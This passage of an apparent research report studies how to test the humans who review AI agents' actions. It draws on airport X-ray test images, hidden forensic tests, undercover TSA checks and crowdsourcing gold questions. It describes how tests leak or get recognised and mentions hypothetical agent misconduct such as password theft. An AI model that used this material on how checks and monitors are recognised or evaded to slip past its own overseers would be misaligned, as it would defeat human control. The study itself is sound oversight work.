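In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) ask whether experiments of this kind could show that a company complies with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly and override it. An auditor could turn this into a checklist of whether the overseer has a stop button, knows about automation bias and has had training, an item the doctors in Lahore would probably have passed.

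The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. This gives much better evidence, but Langer and colleagues note that it takes time, money and expertise in running experiments, and that the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company would have to repeat the test, for example after an update to the AI system or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise, such as starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear.

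They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant and a company could justify its choices after the fact. Setting a minimum detection rate before the test would make that harder. A minimum rate would work for errors such as wrong payments, but not for requirements such as fairness, where experts disagree about the right answer.

### The limits of short experiments

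The Anthropic trial lasted about an hour, and the doctors in Lahore judged six cases each. Experiments this short can't show what happens to a reviewer after six months. But reviewing can be difficult even in a short session. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating, even though they knew that their job was to look for errors and that it would soon be over.

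Studying errors at a realistically low rate takes a lot of reviewers' time. With one error per hundred cases, collecting 50 responses to errors takes 5,000 decisions, or 500 hours at six minutes each. Fifty people could judge 100 cases each, but none of them would have spent months reviewing cases that were nearly all fine.

Real consequences could change the results in either direction. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A reviewer who fears blame for ignoring a monitor's flag might block more harmless cases than participants do in experiments. But if the monitor labels a payment as routine, approving it carries little personal risk, and the reviewer may have less reason to look closely than a volunteer in a study.

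## Operational records from airport X-ray screening

Airports have run hidden tests on screeners at work for more than twenty years, with passengers waiting and consequences for poor results. The method, threat image projection (TIP), adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. It is the largest and best-studied use of hidden tests on working staff. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from one European airport, where 728 screeners saw 1.2 million test images.

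### How threat image projection works

Each test starts with a library of X-ray pictures that show a weapon without a bag around it. In Britain the government centrally approves the library for screening equipment, and the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) officially lists it. The airport in the European study had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 pictures. Roughly 600 of these showed bombs, and most of the others showed guns or knives. Each weapon appeared in four pictures, from different angles.

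While a screener is working, the software picks a picture at random and inserts it at a random position in the image of a real passenger's bag. Airports do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the software removes the picture and the screener inspects the bag again, because it could still contain something dangerous. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosives. If the bag contains a test image and the screener doesn't press the button in time, a message shows that they missed it.

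The software records every hit and miss, and the airport calculates a detection rate for each screener. Under European rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must take extra training and pass a test in reading X-ray images before they return to work. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the American system. Managers at each airport check the scores every month and retrain anyone below a target that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) keeps secret. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

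Screeners know that the software is monitoring them, so this is a disclosed programme.

Hold baggage allows a different method, because many of its screeners work away from the passengers and never see the bag itself. The software can show them a complete image prepared in advance, with or without a bomb. The images without a bomb work like harmless probes and give a proper false alarm rate. Cabin screeners sit next to the machine and would notice that the bag on the screen wasn't the one on the belt, so the software records only how often they stop a bag that contained no test. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that this rate varied from 0% to 19% among the cabin screeners studied. But many of these stops aren't mistakes, because the bags really do contain something forbidden, such as a large bottle of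 water.

### How realistic the test images look

A screener who can recognise a fake image may score well without being good at finding weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, measured how often the images look unrealistic. They first interviewed nine screeners about faults noticed at work. Then 51 other screeners rated 600 test images from 14 machines at their own airport, and at least 12 of them rated each image.

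The ratings covered several kinds of fault, which the researchers call artefacts. In a placement artefact, the weapon seems to pass through another object, such as the solid heel of a shoe. In an alignment artefact, it lies at an odd angle to everything around it. In a distortion artefact, its shape is wrong for its position relative to the X-ray source. The screeners also rated whether the scene made sense, because several interviewees had complained about tests such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

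| Problem | All test images | Weapon in a bag | Weapon among loose items in a tray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placement artefact | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Alignment artefact | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either of these | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Distortion artefact | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrealistic scene | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any problem | 34% | 8% | 65% |

These figures may overstate what a busy screener notices. The participants had an hour's introduction to the artefacts and could display a red frame around the weapon. When asked for a general opinion before considering particular faults, they called only 14% of the images artificial. All 600 images were also tests, so there was no comparison with real weapons, which might sometimes look odd too. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb on their screens and may not know exactly what one should look like.

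An artefact inflates the score only if it helps people find the weapon. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this with 83 more screeners. Each searched 600 images, a quarter of which contained a projected weapon from the earlier study. Screeners found misaligned weapons about 6.5 percentage points more often, probably because an object at an odd angle attracts the eye before the screener has identified it. Placement artefacts made no difference. A screener can notice that a bomb passes through a heel only after seeing the two as separate objects, and by then has probably found the bomb.

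Only about one test image in six was misaligned, so the overall effect was small. Without alignment artefacts, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This estimate comes from a statistical model of existing images, not from an experiment that added or removed the artefacts.

Simple bags distorted the score much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images of simple bags and trays, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a full suitcase, so the usual score makes screeners look better than they are. The researchers recommend projecting weapons into fuller bags more often, which would also reduce the share of images with artefacts from 24% to about 6%. The software would need to judge how full a bag is. Airports should still run some tests on simple bags, or screeners may stop looking at them carefully.

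For the manufacturer with the purchasing agent, this suggests that the control team should make a file look authentic and also hide the fault where a real one would be. Even an authentic-looking file is too easy if the wrong supplier's name is in the first line.

### How many tests a stable score needs

Every screener gets a different random mix of tests. One may see several guns in nearly empty trays while another sees bombs in crowded rucksacks. Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many tests it takes for these differences to average out. They randomly split each screener's tests into two halves, compared the two detection rates across all screeners, and repeated this 10,000 times.

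The comparison measures *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. It ranges from 0, where chance explains all the differences, to 1, where chance explains none. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

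| Half-year | Tests needed for 0.7 | Tests needed for 0.8 | Tests needed for 0.9 | Screeners with too few tests for 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

The number of tests needed to measure screeners reliably doubled over the four years because their scores became more alike. Once nearly everyone detects more than 90% of the test images, the remaining differences are small and hard to distinguish from chance. While the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 tests were enough for a reliability of 0.7.

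Reliability rose with the number of tests almost exactly as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should:

reliability with k times as many tests = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original score. The average screener saw 345 test images in six months, or about 58 a month. Over the four years, it took an average of 125 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, so by the formula a monthly score has a reliability of only about 0.5. If American screeners see a similar number of test images, about half of the variation in their monthly scores is due to chance, and under its rule TSA will often send the wrong people for retraining.

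A reviewer at the manufacturer gets ten harmful probes a quarter. If reviewers differed from each other about as much as the screeners did, the reliability of a quarterly score would be less than 0.2.

### Whether the scores reflect real skill

A stable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting computer-generated pictures. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the results of 1,184 undercover tests, in which people tried to get real weapons in their baggage past the same screeners. The screeners found 79% of these weapons. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the test images, the odds of finding the real weapon rose by nearly 50%. A screener who scored one standard deviation above someone who finds 79% would find about 85%.

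This is good evidence that threat image projection measures a real skill, although the link is modest. Mitroff and colleagues earlier found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. The new analysis uses much more data, but all from a single airport. It also uses scores from both the six months before and the six months after each undercover test, so it doesn't quite show that a score predicts later performance.

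Screeners detected a larger share of the test images than of the real weapons, so a screener who catches 90% of test images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. The scores are more trustworthy for comparing screeners with each other, or for comparing the same screeners under different conditions.

One such comparison concerns time spent at the screen. European rules limit cabin screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which screeners worked in a remote room for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate fell over the session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The manufacturer could use probes to test whether its reviewers miss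 more late in the day or when the queue is long, but with about 50 harmful probes a quarter, it would detect only a very large difference.

### Repeated images and the size of the library

At the European airport, the average detection rate rose from year to year and reached about 90% after two and a half years. The screeners may have improved through training and experience. They may also have begun to recognise the pictures, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

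If the two libraries had no pictures in common, they held about 2,000 pictures of some 500 weapons. At 690 tests a year, a screener would see the same picture roughly once every three years but the same weapon more than once a year, usually from another angle and always in a different bag. Screeners were therefore more likely to remember a particular weapon than a whole test image. People who review AI systems may remember more, because a purchasing file has names and a story. They might recognise an invented supplier after seeing it once.

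Hofer and Schwaninger found signs of an overused library much earlier. Their 333 cabin screeners had practised for several weeks with the standard library later used to measure them, and most had apparently reached their best score before the measurement began. Even with seven months of data, screeners' detection rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33, far too low for judging individuals.

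The 74 hold-baggage screeners in the same paper had practised on images that were not in the test. Their library had about 1,000 prepared images, covering 64 types of bomb in bags of eight levels of difficulty, each with a harmless version. With six months or more of data, the correlation was above 0.9. Familiarity can't explain the whole gap, because the hold images were also harder and always showed a bomb in the same place in the same bag.

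Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. According to GAO, TSA may similarly remove images that nearly everyone detects, and it reviews those that many people miss in case they are unrealistically hard. Replacing images helps to distinguish good screeners from poor ones, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. If an airport adds harder images whenever the detection rate rises, the rate may hardly change even while screeners improve. An airport with thousands of tests a week could run old and new images side by side to measure the difference in difficulty. The manufacturer has too few probes for that, so it would have to try both sets on former reviewers.

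### Missing data and the law in the United States

In 2003, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, TSA wasn't using threat image projection, though it planned to activate the system with many more images than before. By 2009, TSA required every airport to send its threat image projection results to a national database each month. GAO checked the data for 2009 to 2014 and found large gaps. In the worst year, 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results.

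Some results were missing because staff had to copy them by hand from older X-ray machines, and at some airports they didn't. Software problems on some new machines also kept the projection of test images off for long periods. TSA had no routine way to find out which airports' results were missing, and it was using the incomplete data to decide which images to replace. GAO judged the data too unreliable to describe national trends.

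TSA also made little use of the data it did receive. Managers at all ten airports that GAO contacted used the scores to decide who needed training, but TSA didn't analyse them nationally. After GAO's report, TSA began sending out monthly lists of airports with missing results. It also analysed several months of national data and concluded in July 2017 that the system keeps screeners vigilant but doesn't help to design their training, because it inserts threats into bags at random. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation. TSA's reason isn't entirely convincing. Random insertion makes a single miss hard to interpret, since the bag may have been unusually crowded, but TSA could still count which weapons screeners miss most often over thousands of tests.

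Section 44935 of Title 49 of the United States Code requires TSA to provide for the "operational testing" of screeners on the job, in addition to an annual review of their skills. A screener who fails an operational test must complete remedial training before performing that task again. The section doesn't mention threat image projection. GAO applies the term "operational testing" to undercover tests and attributes retraining after low test-image scores to TSA's own policy. These rules cover only airport security screeners, so they don't require companies to test the people who review their AI systems.

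### What carries over to AI review

Screeners work much faster than people who review AI transcripts. In the 2025 experiment on artefacts, screeners finished 600 images in 60 to 90 minutes, or six to nine seconds per image. A long AI transcript may take an hour to read. A reviewer who spent 35 hours a week on such transcripts would finish about 900 in six months. If harmful probes made up 2.9% of them, the rate at the European airport, the reviewer would see 26, compared with the average screener's 345. Raising the number of probes to 125 would take almost 14% of the reviewer's working time. Few companies would pay for that, so an AI company should expect to measure teams rather than individuals.

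Airports also have the advantage of an obvious right answer, such as whether a bag contains a gun, so the software can immediately show the screener a hit or a miss. But a reviewer may approve an AI agent's action for a good reason that the probe's author overlooked, and an automatic message saying "you missed a test" would then be wrong. Somebody should read the reviewer's explanation before recording a miss.

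Tests are also easier to make at an airport. The software can combine any of 1,000 pictures with any passenger's bag, so the supply is almost unlimited. Even so, a quarter of the results had a visible artefact. A company can't produce convincing probes by pasting a stolen password into random agent logs. But AI reviewers, like hold-baggage screeners, see only what is on the screen, so the control team can prepare complete cases in advance.

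Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as test images may conclude that a suspicious bag is safe when an immediate message tells them it wasn't a test. A reviewer who has come to think that serious misconduct happens only in tests could make the same mistake with a real case. AI companies should avoid this false reassurance by showing reviewers the same confirmation after every decision.

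Equipment changes cause problems even for an established system. Airports are now buying scanners that produce three-dimensional images, and Wang, Megherbi and Breckon's *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes extending the method to these scanners as a significant challenge. A company may replace its AI agent, monitor or review software several times a year, and any of these changes could stop the probes from appearing or their results from being saved. The manufacturer's control team should separately count the probes it sends to each reviewer and compare that count with the recorded results every week.

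## Comparisons of announced and unannounced tests

Airport screeners know that the software tests them, so their scores can't show how much knowing this changes their work. To measure this observer effect, researchers must compare results on the same task from people who know that a case is a test and people who don't. If nothing else differs, the gap between the two detection rates is how much an announced test overstates ordinary performance.

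Announced and unannounced tests usually differ in more than whether the reviewers know about the test. The radiologists in the American breast-screening service caught 70% of the inserted cancers at work, while those who later read the same cases in a laboratory caught 88%. But cancers were rare at work and made up half of the laboratory set, so knowing about the test may explain only part of the 18-point gap.

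### Labelled and disguised laboratory samples

Clinical laboratories in the United States regularly analyse samples from an outside organisation that knows what is in them, a practice called *proficiency testing*. According to Westgard, a training website for laboratory staff, regulations require it for many tests, but there is little strong research on its value. The staff don't know what a sample contains, but they normally know it was sent to test them and can take extra care with it.

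The Los Angeles Times (1986) described the same arrangement in drug screening. Laboratories usually scored 90% to 95% on these "open" tests, but only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled with the two main testing bodies.

Laboratories seem to do worse when they don't know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study that sent out both samples labelled as tests and samples disguised as routine work. False negatives and false positives were both more common with the disguised samples.

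Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, tried both announced and disguised tests on 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. They added common drugs to some urine samples, at levels typical of casual use, and left others drug-free. The laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in the disguised samples, but the researchers had serious difficulty carrying out the disguised tests and comparing them with the announced ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

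Some apparent misses in studies like this may not have been mistakes. A drug laboratory has a cut-off, a concentration below which it reports a sample as negative. If the cut-off is 300 units and the test sample contains 200, "negative" is the right answer under the laboratory's rules but counts as a miss. *Status of drugs-of-abuse testing in urine* suggests that earlier studies may have scored laboratories unfairly for this reason. Its own tests, in 1987, used only concentrations that the laboratories accepted for testing, and it concluded that urine testing can be accurate.

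Hidden tests are especially prone to this problem, because nobody can discuss the cut-off with a laboratory that doesn't know about the test. The same could happen with the manufacturer's purchasing agent. If the reviewers' instructions tell them to ignore price differences below €50, a probe with a €30 overcharge measures a disagreement about the rules. The control team should therefore check every probe against the instructions that reviewers follow.

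### The Houston blind testing programme

Crime laboratories also take proficiency tests, and analysts can often tell from the packaging and paperwork that the sample isn't real evidence. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) stated that analysts in every other American crime laboratory knew when they were taking such a test. Its own analysts often didn't, because in September 2015 it began a "blind" programme that sent fake cases through the same channels as real ones. Analysts knew that the programme existed, so in the terms used here the tests were disclosed but unannounced.

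Quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent each case. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol level, remove the supplier's label and put the tubes in an ordinary police kit. They get the suspect's name from an online name generator and the case number from the police records system, close to the date of the supposed offence. They take the kit to the police property room, where it receives a police barcode. Requests for analysis normally carry an officer's name, so several officers have given the quality staff permission to use theirs. The staff tell the named officer about each fake case because an analyst might call with a question.

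The centre also has to keep its fake evidence out of real investigations. Its fake fingerprint cases involve only burglaries and other nonviolent crimes, because analysts search prints from those crimes only in a local database, which holds the volunteers' fingerprints under invented names. An internal list of DNA profiles prevents test samples from entering the national DNA database.

Between September 2015 and December 2018, analysts completed 861 of these hidden tests and recognised 51, or 6%.

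| Type of work | Hidden tests completed | Recognised | Share recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol and drugs in blood or urine | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Examiners recognized tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples produced almost identical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never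 examined it.

Recognition at this rate would inflate a detection rate only slightly, from a true 60% to about 62%. Some analysts may have recognised a test without reporting it, but Houston gave a coffee-shop gift card for every correct guess, so they had a reason to report.

The analysts completed every hidden test satisfactorily, so knowing about the tests could hardly have improved their scores. This is the best evidence against a large observer effect in skilled work, but it is limited because Hundl and colleagues report no scores from open tests for comparison. The marking was also generous in places. For example, an analyst who found no fingerprint on an object still passed by using the right sequence of methods. The overall record is long, but 16 DNA tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%.

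The tests also revealed mistakes that didn't count as failures. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request for a fingerprint examination, made by ticking a box on a form, and the drug analysis then made that examination impossible. The centre responded by adding another check. An announced test sent straight to the analyst might not have included the form. Other surprising results came from the testers' mistakes, such as contaminating a cocaine sample with methamphetamine.

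Hidden tests can cost more or less than open ones. In 2018, supplies for hidden seized-drug tests cost the centre $165, compared with $3,060 for open tests from outside. For blood and urine, the hidden tests cost $28,901 and the open ones $1,765. These figures leave out labour, and Hundl and colleagues think a hidden-testing programme needs at least two full-time staff.

### Hand washing and the Hawthorne effect

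People often call the observer effect the *Hawthorne effect*, after Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. In the 1920s and early 1930s, researchers there changed the lighting, breaks, hours and pay of small groups of workers. Output rose after many of the changes, and later writers attributed this to the attention the workers received. The studies are weak evidence for that explanation. The best-known experiment followed only a handful of workers and changed several conditions over time, so better pay or more rest could also explain the increase.

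Hospitals offer a more direct test. Many send an observer to the wards to record whether staff clean their hands when they should, and some have compared these records with data from hidden observers, cameras or electronic sensors. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies that used an open and a hidden method at the same time. In the six with usable figures, the effect of visible observation ranged from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%. The abstract of the published version gives the lower end as −6.9%, which means that staff did slightly worse when openly observed in at least one comparison.

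The effect was smallest in intensive care (4.2%), larger in transplant units (16.4%), and largest in studies of whole hospitals. Staff who treat very vulnerable patients may already clean their hands more reliably, which leaves less room for improvement. Managers may also have sent the researchers to wards where staff already had good habits.

In one study, staff cleaned their hands 4.08 times an hour before an open observation and 5.72 times during it, an increase of 40%. The rate was still 5.6 shortly after the observation ended, but an hour later it had fallen to 4.06.

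These numbers are rough. Some hidden observers had only a day of training and a day of supervised practice. Staff may have recognised others, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Most electronic systems register only some of the occasions when staff should clean their hands. Purssell and colleagues still find clear evidence of an effect on general wards. The World Health Organization advises against hidden observation because staff who discover it may become mistrustful and resentful.

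Observation probably affects hand washing more than it affects fault-finding. Ward staff know how to wash their hands and fail to do so mainly because they forget or are in a hurry, and a visible observer helps with both. A reviewer who knows about a test will probably open more of the file, but may still not understand what is wrong with it.

The manufacturer could measure the extra effort without probes. Its software can log whether reviewers open the supplier's record before they decide, though opening a record doesn't prove that they read it. Suppose they open it in 60% of ordinary cases and 70% of cases during an announced test. About 350 cases under each condition, less than a week's escalations, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only five reviewers, one person's habits could distort the result, so the company should repeat the comparison over several weeks.

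### Undercover tests at airport checkpoints

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported for ABC News that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of 4% (95% interval about 1% to 12%). The count came from officials who knew the results of a classified report. The Homeland Security secretary would not describe those results, but the department reassigned TSA's acting head, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*.

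Screeners scored much higher than this 4% on projected test images, but the observer effect may not explain the difference, because the undercover tests were probably far more difficult. The testers knew the screening procedures in detail, and a former head of TSA had called such testers "super terrorists". The tests also covered more than reading X-ray images. One tester set off a metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. At the European airport described earlier, screeners found 79% of the real weapons in undercover tests. Those tests were also unannounced, so the difference between 4% and 79% must come from something else.

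TSA has better evidence on the effect of advance warning, because different teams repeated the same tests. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat undercover tests that local TSA staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, according to GAO. TSA had already suspected that some local tests weren't secret, because a few airports had unusually high detection rates. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers screeners wouldn't recognise. After TSA told local managers about the contractor's results, the gap between the two sets of results narrowed.

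TSA then set up its own headquarters teams to do the contractor's job. In 2019, GAO compared their results with those of the local teams, using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three six-month periods, screeners at passenger checkpoints had lower detection rates when headquarters ran the tests, and the gap exceeded the limit TSA had set for reliable results. The rates are classified, so the size of the gap isn't public.

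GAO's auditors also watched some of the tests. At one airport, the local official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, as he routinely did during tests. At another, a screener told the auditors that the local team always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test the auditors saw, but failed many of the headquarters tests.

Advance warning may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams bought some of their own materials and packed their own bags, so their fake bombs may have been easier to find. Tests of checked baggage showed no gap larger than TSA's limit. Machines do much of the detection there, and screeners may have less chance to recognise a tester. AI reviewers are in a similar position because they see only a file on a screen, so their most likely warnings of a test are clues in the file and gossip between colleagues.

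TSA's separate Inspection office, which also runs undercover tests, takes stronger precautions. It tells the airport's security director only immediately before a test. It tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because it has found no reliable way to stop news of the test from spreading. Its testers can't return to the same airport for a set period, and it discards a result if the screener has already been tested with the same item. The results of Inspection's tests are classified too. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019), the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, runs its own undercover tests and told Congress that they continued to reveal "persistent and troubling problems".

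The manufacturer could copy TSA's method of comparing two teams. An accountant from another site could occasionally insert probes of the same kinds and difficulty as the control team's. If reviewers did much worse on the accountant's probes, the control team's tests would probably be leaking. At TSA, an easy or badly hidden test used to make a local manager's airport look good. TSA then began judging local managers partly on whether their airports' results stayed close to those of headquarters, which gives them a reason to keep tests secret.

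### How much an announced test could overstate AI reviewers' performance

No published experiment seems to compare announced and unannounced tests of people who review AI systems. The radiologists are the closest comparison, since they too were specialists looking for rare problems in a long series of mostly harmless cases. A gap of 10 to 20 percentage points would therefore not be surprising for AI reviewers, but this is a guess based mainly on one small experiment. Houston's results suggest that the gap could also be close to zero when people follow a fixed procedure and rely heavily on instruments.

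The gap between announced and unannounced tests should be largest for faults that any careful reader would notice. If the manufacturer's reviewers approve a payment because they never compared the payee with the order, warning them about a test may make them check. A warning won't help a reviewer who sees a dangerous command in an agent's log and doesn't know what it does. A company should therefore compare the two kinds of test separately for easy and hard faults.

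Announced tests usually contain many more faults than ordinary work does, which also makes people more willing to report faults. A company deciding how far to trust an examination score hardly needs to know whether the announcement or the extra faults inflated it. A regulator who accepts a score of 88% on a test in which half the cases are faulty may be approving reviewers who catch 70% of faults at work.

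The manufacturer could isolate the effect of announcing tests by varying only the announcement. In randomly chosen weeks, the control team would tell reviewers that the queue contains tests. In the other weeks, it would insert the same mix of tests without an announcement. Reviewers would have to know that these weeks may contain tests too. Otherwise, they might relax more than usual, which would make the effect of the announcement look larger.

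At four harmful probes a week, detecting a difference between 85% and 70% would take about 60 weeks in total. At Anthropic, people review only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If harmful probes equaled 5% of that number, the same comparison would take almost two years. Only a company that reviews many more cases, or several companies working together, could measure the effect quickly.

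### When reviewers only suspect a test

Most companies will tell reviewers that probes exist, so reviewers will know that any case could be a test. None of these studies compares such a programme with one that staff know nothing about. But the hand-washing study suggests that people respond mainly to signs that somebody is watching now, since the improvement disappeared soon after the observer left. A general notice that 2% of cases are tests may therefore have little effect after a few months.

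A specific clue is much more informative. Suppose 2% of the cases in the queue are probes, and every probe contains an unusual date format that appears in only 1% of real cases. A reviewer who knows this and sees the format can be about 67% sure that the case is a probe. Reviewers who learn the clue can then be careful only with those cases.

The manufacturer can check its time records for signs that reviewers recognize the probes. If reviewers spend eight minutes on harmless probes and six on similar harmless payments, they can probably tell which cases are probes. Harmful probes are less useful for this comparison because a real fault also takes time to investigate.

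Houston instead asks its analysts to report and explain their suspicions, so the quality staff can see what to fix. A correct guess earns the gift card and a wrong one costs a dollar. If the card is worth $5, an analyst gains on average by guessing whenever there is more than a 17% chance that a case is a test. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme. They don't report how many real cases analysts mistook for tests, so some of the 51 correct guesses may have been luck.

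AI companies could ask reviewers to report suspected tests without offering payment for the reports, since payment encourages reviewers to look for tests when they should be looking for faults. Reviewers should record a suspicion only after deciding the case. Otherwise, a reviewer who is convinced that an agent's theft of a password is a test might click "suspected test" and leave the agent running.

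## Hidden control questions in crowd work and how workers learn them

Houston's analysts recognised a test when something about it looked wrong. Reviewers can recognise even a flawless test case if it appears twice, because real cases almost never repeat. Companies that pay people online to label data have dealt with this problem for years. They call their hidden tests *gold questions*, which are ordinary-looking tasks whose answers the company already knows.

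### How gold questions work

A worker on a labelling platform might get a page of ten customer reviews and have to say whether each one complains about size, fit or neither. One of the ten is a gold question. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) describe the default settings of the platform Figure Eight in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. New workers started with a page of ten gold questions, and every later page mixed one in with nine ordinary questions. To count as trusted, a worker had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% right. The data-labelling company Appen has a similar rule. According to its *Quality Management*, workers whose accuracy falls below the minimum lose the job, and their answers don't go into the final data.

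The customer usually doesn't know these workers and can't watch them, and careless labels may end up training an AI model. Agreement between workers is a partial check, but only in a large group. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post by engineers at the health AI company Qure.ai, notes that with three annotators "a shared mistake is invisible". The company therefore hides three gold recordings in every batch of 30. Content moderation uses known answers too. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest judges the decisions of both human moderators and language models against a set of expert-curated cases.

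Gold questions are used mainly to decide who keeps working and whose labels count, whereas the manufacturer uses its probes to estimate how many wrong payments its reviewers miss. Because crowd workers lose income when they fail, they have a stronger reason than salaried reviewers to find out which questions are tests.

### How many control questions are enough

Every gold question uses up a paid answer that produces no new label. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best compromise for tasks such as guessing prices. In their simplest model, each worker guesses too high or too low by a constant amount. The company measures this bias with gold questions, corrects for it and averages the workers' answers. The expected squared error is:

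error = (σ² ÷ r) × (1 + 1/k)

Here σ² is the random variation in the answers, r is the number of workers who answer each ordinary question, and k is the number of gold questions per worker. Going from one gold question to ten lowers the last factor from 2 to 1.1. Another ten lower it only to 1.05, and they reduce r because workers answer fewer ordinary questions. The best number of gold questions is roughly the square root of the number of questions a worker answers, or about 10 out of 100. A company that also scores workers by how well they agree on ordinary questions needs fewer gold questions.

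The square-root rule doesn't suit the manufacturer. The rule minimises the error in answers that several people have given to the same question, but at the manufacturer one person decides each case, and the company wants to know the miss rate. Each reviewer decides about 1,040 escalations a quarter, so the rule would suggest 32 probes instead of the present 20. Measuring the miss rate takes far more than that.

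### How workers can find gold questions together

According to Checco and colleagues, a good gold set should be small enough to afford, and its questions should rarely repeat, have clear answers and be indistinguishable from real ones. Keeping the set small conflicts with the other aims, mainly because its questions soon repeat. Figure Eight never showed a worker the same gold question twice, but it showed each one to many workers, whereas it showed each ordinary question to only three by default. Workers who compare the questions they were shown can therefore identify the gold ones by how often they come up. The same three researchers first described this weakness in 2018, in *All That Glitters Is Gold*.

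The later paper calculates that in a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones, workers who pooled their knowledge could identify almost every gold question once 50 of them had taken part. The researchers then replayed the records of two real labelling jobs, assuming that workers answered only the suspected gold questions carefully. Workers could have skipped about half of the questions in one job, and about four-fifths in some versions of the other, while keeping their accuracy above the 70% limit. These figures assume that every worker cooperates. If only one in ten did, they would save hardly any time.

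Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 people, some saw a signal that correctly marked each gold question. They spent more time on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others, and their accuracy per page rose from 79% to 87%. Checco and colleagues suggest that people may work better when they worry less about hidden monitoring. The result may not carry over to ordinary work, because the customer supplied the signals and the job was short.

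Crowd workers are mostly strangers who each stay briefly, so they learn to recognize gold questions mainly by sharing them with each other. An AI company's reviewers are few and stay for months or years, so they can remember a probe themselves. They can also tell each other about it in person, without special software.

### Workers who let a language model answer

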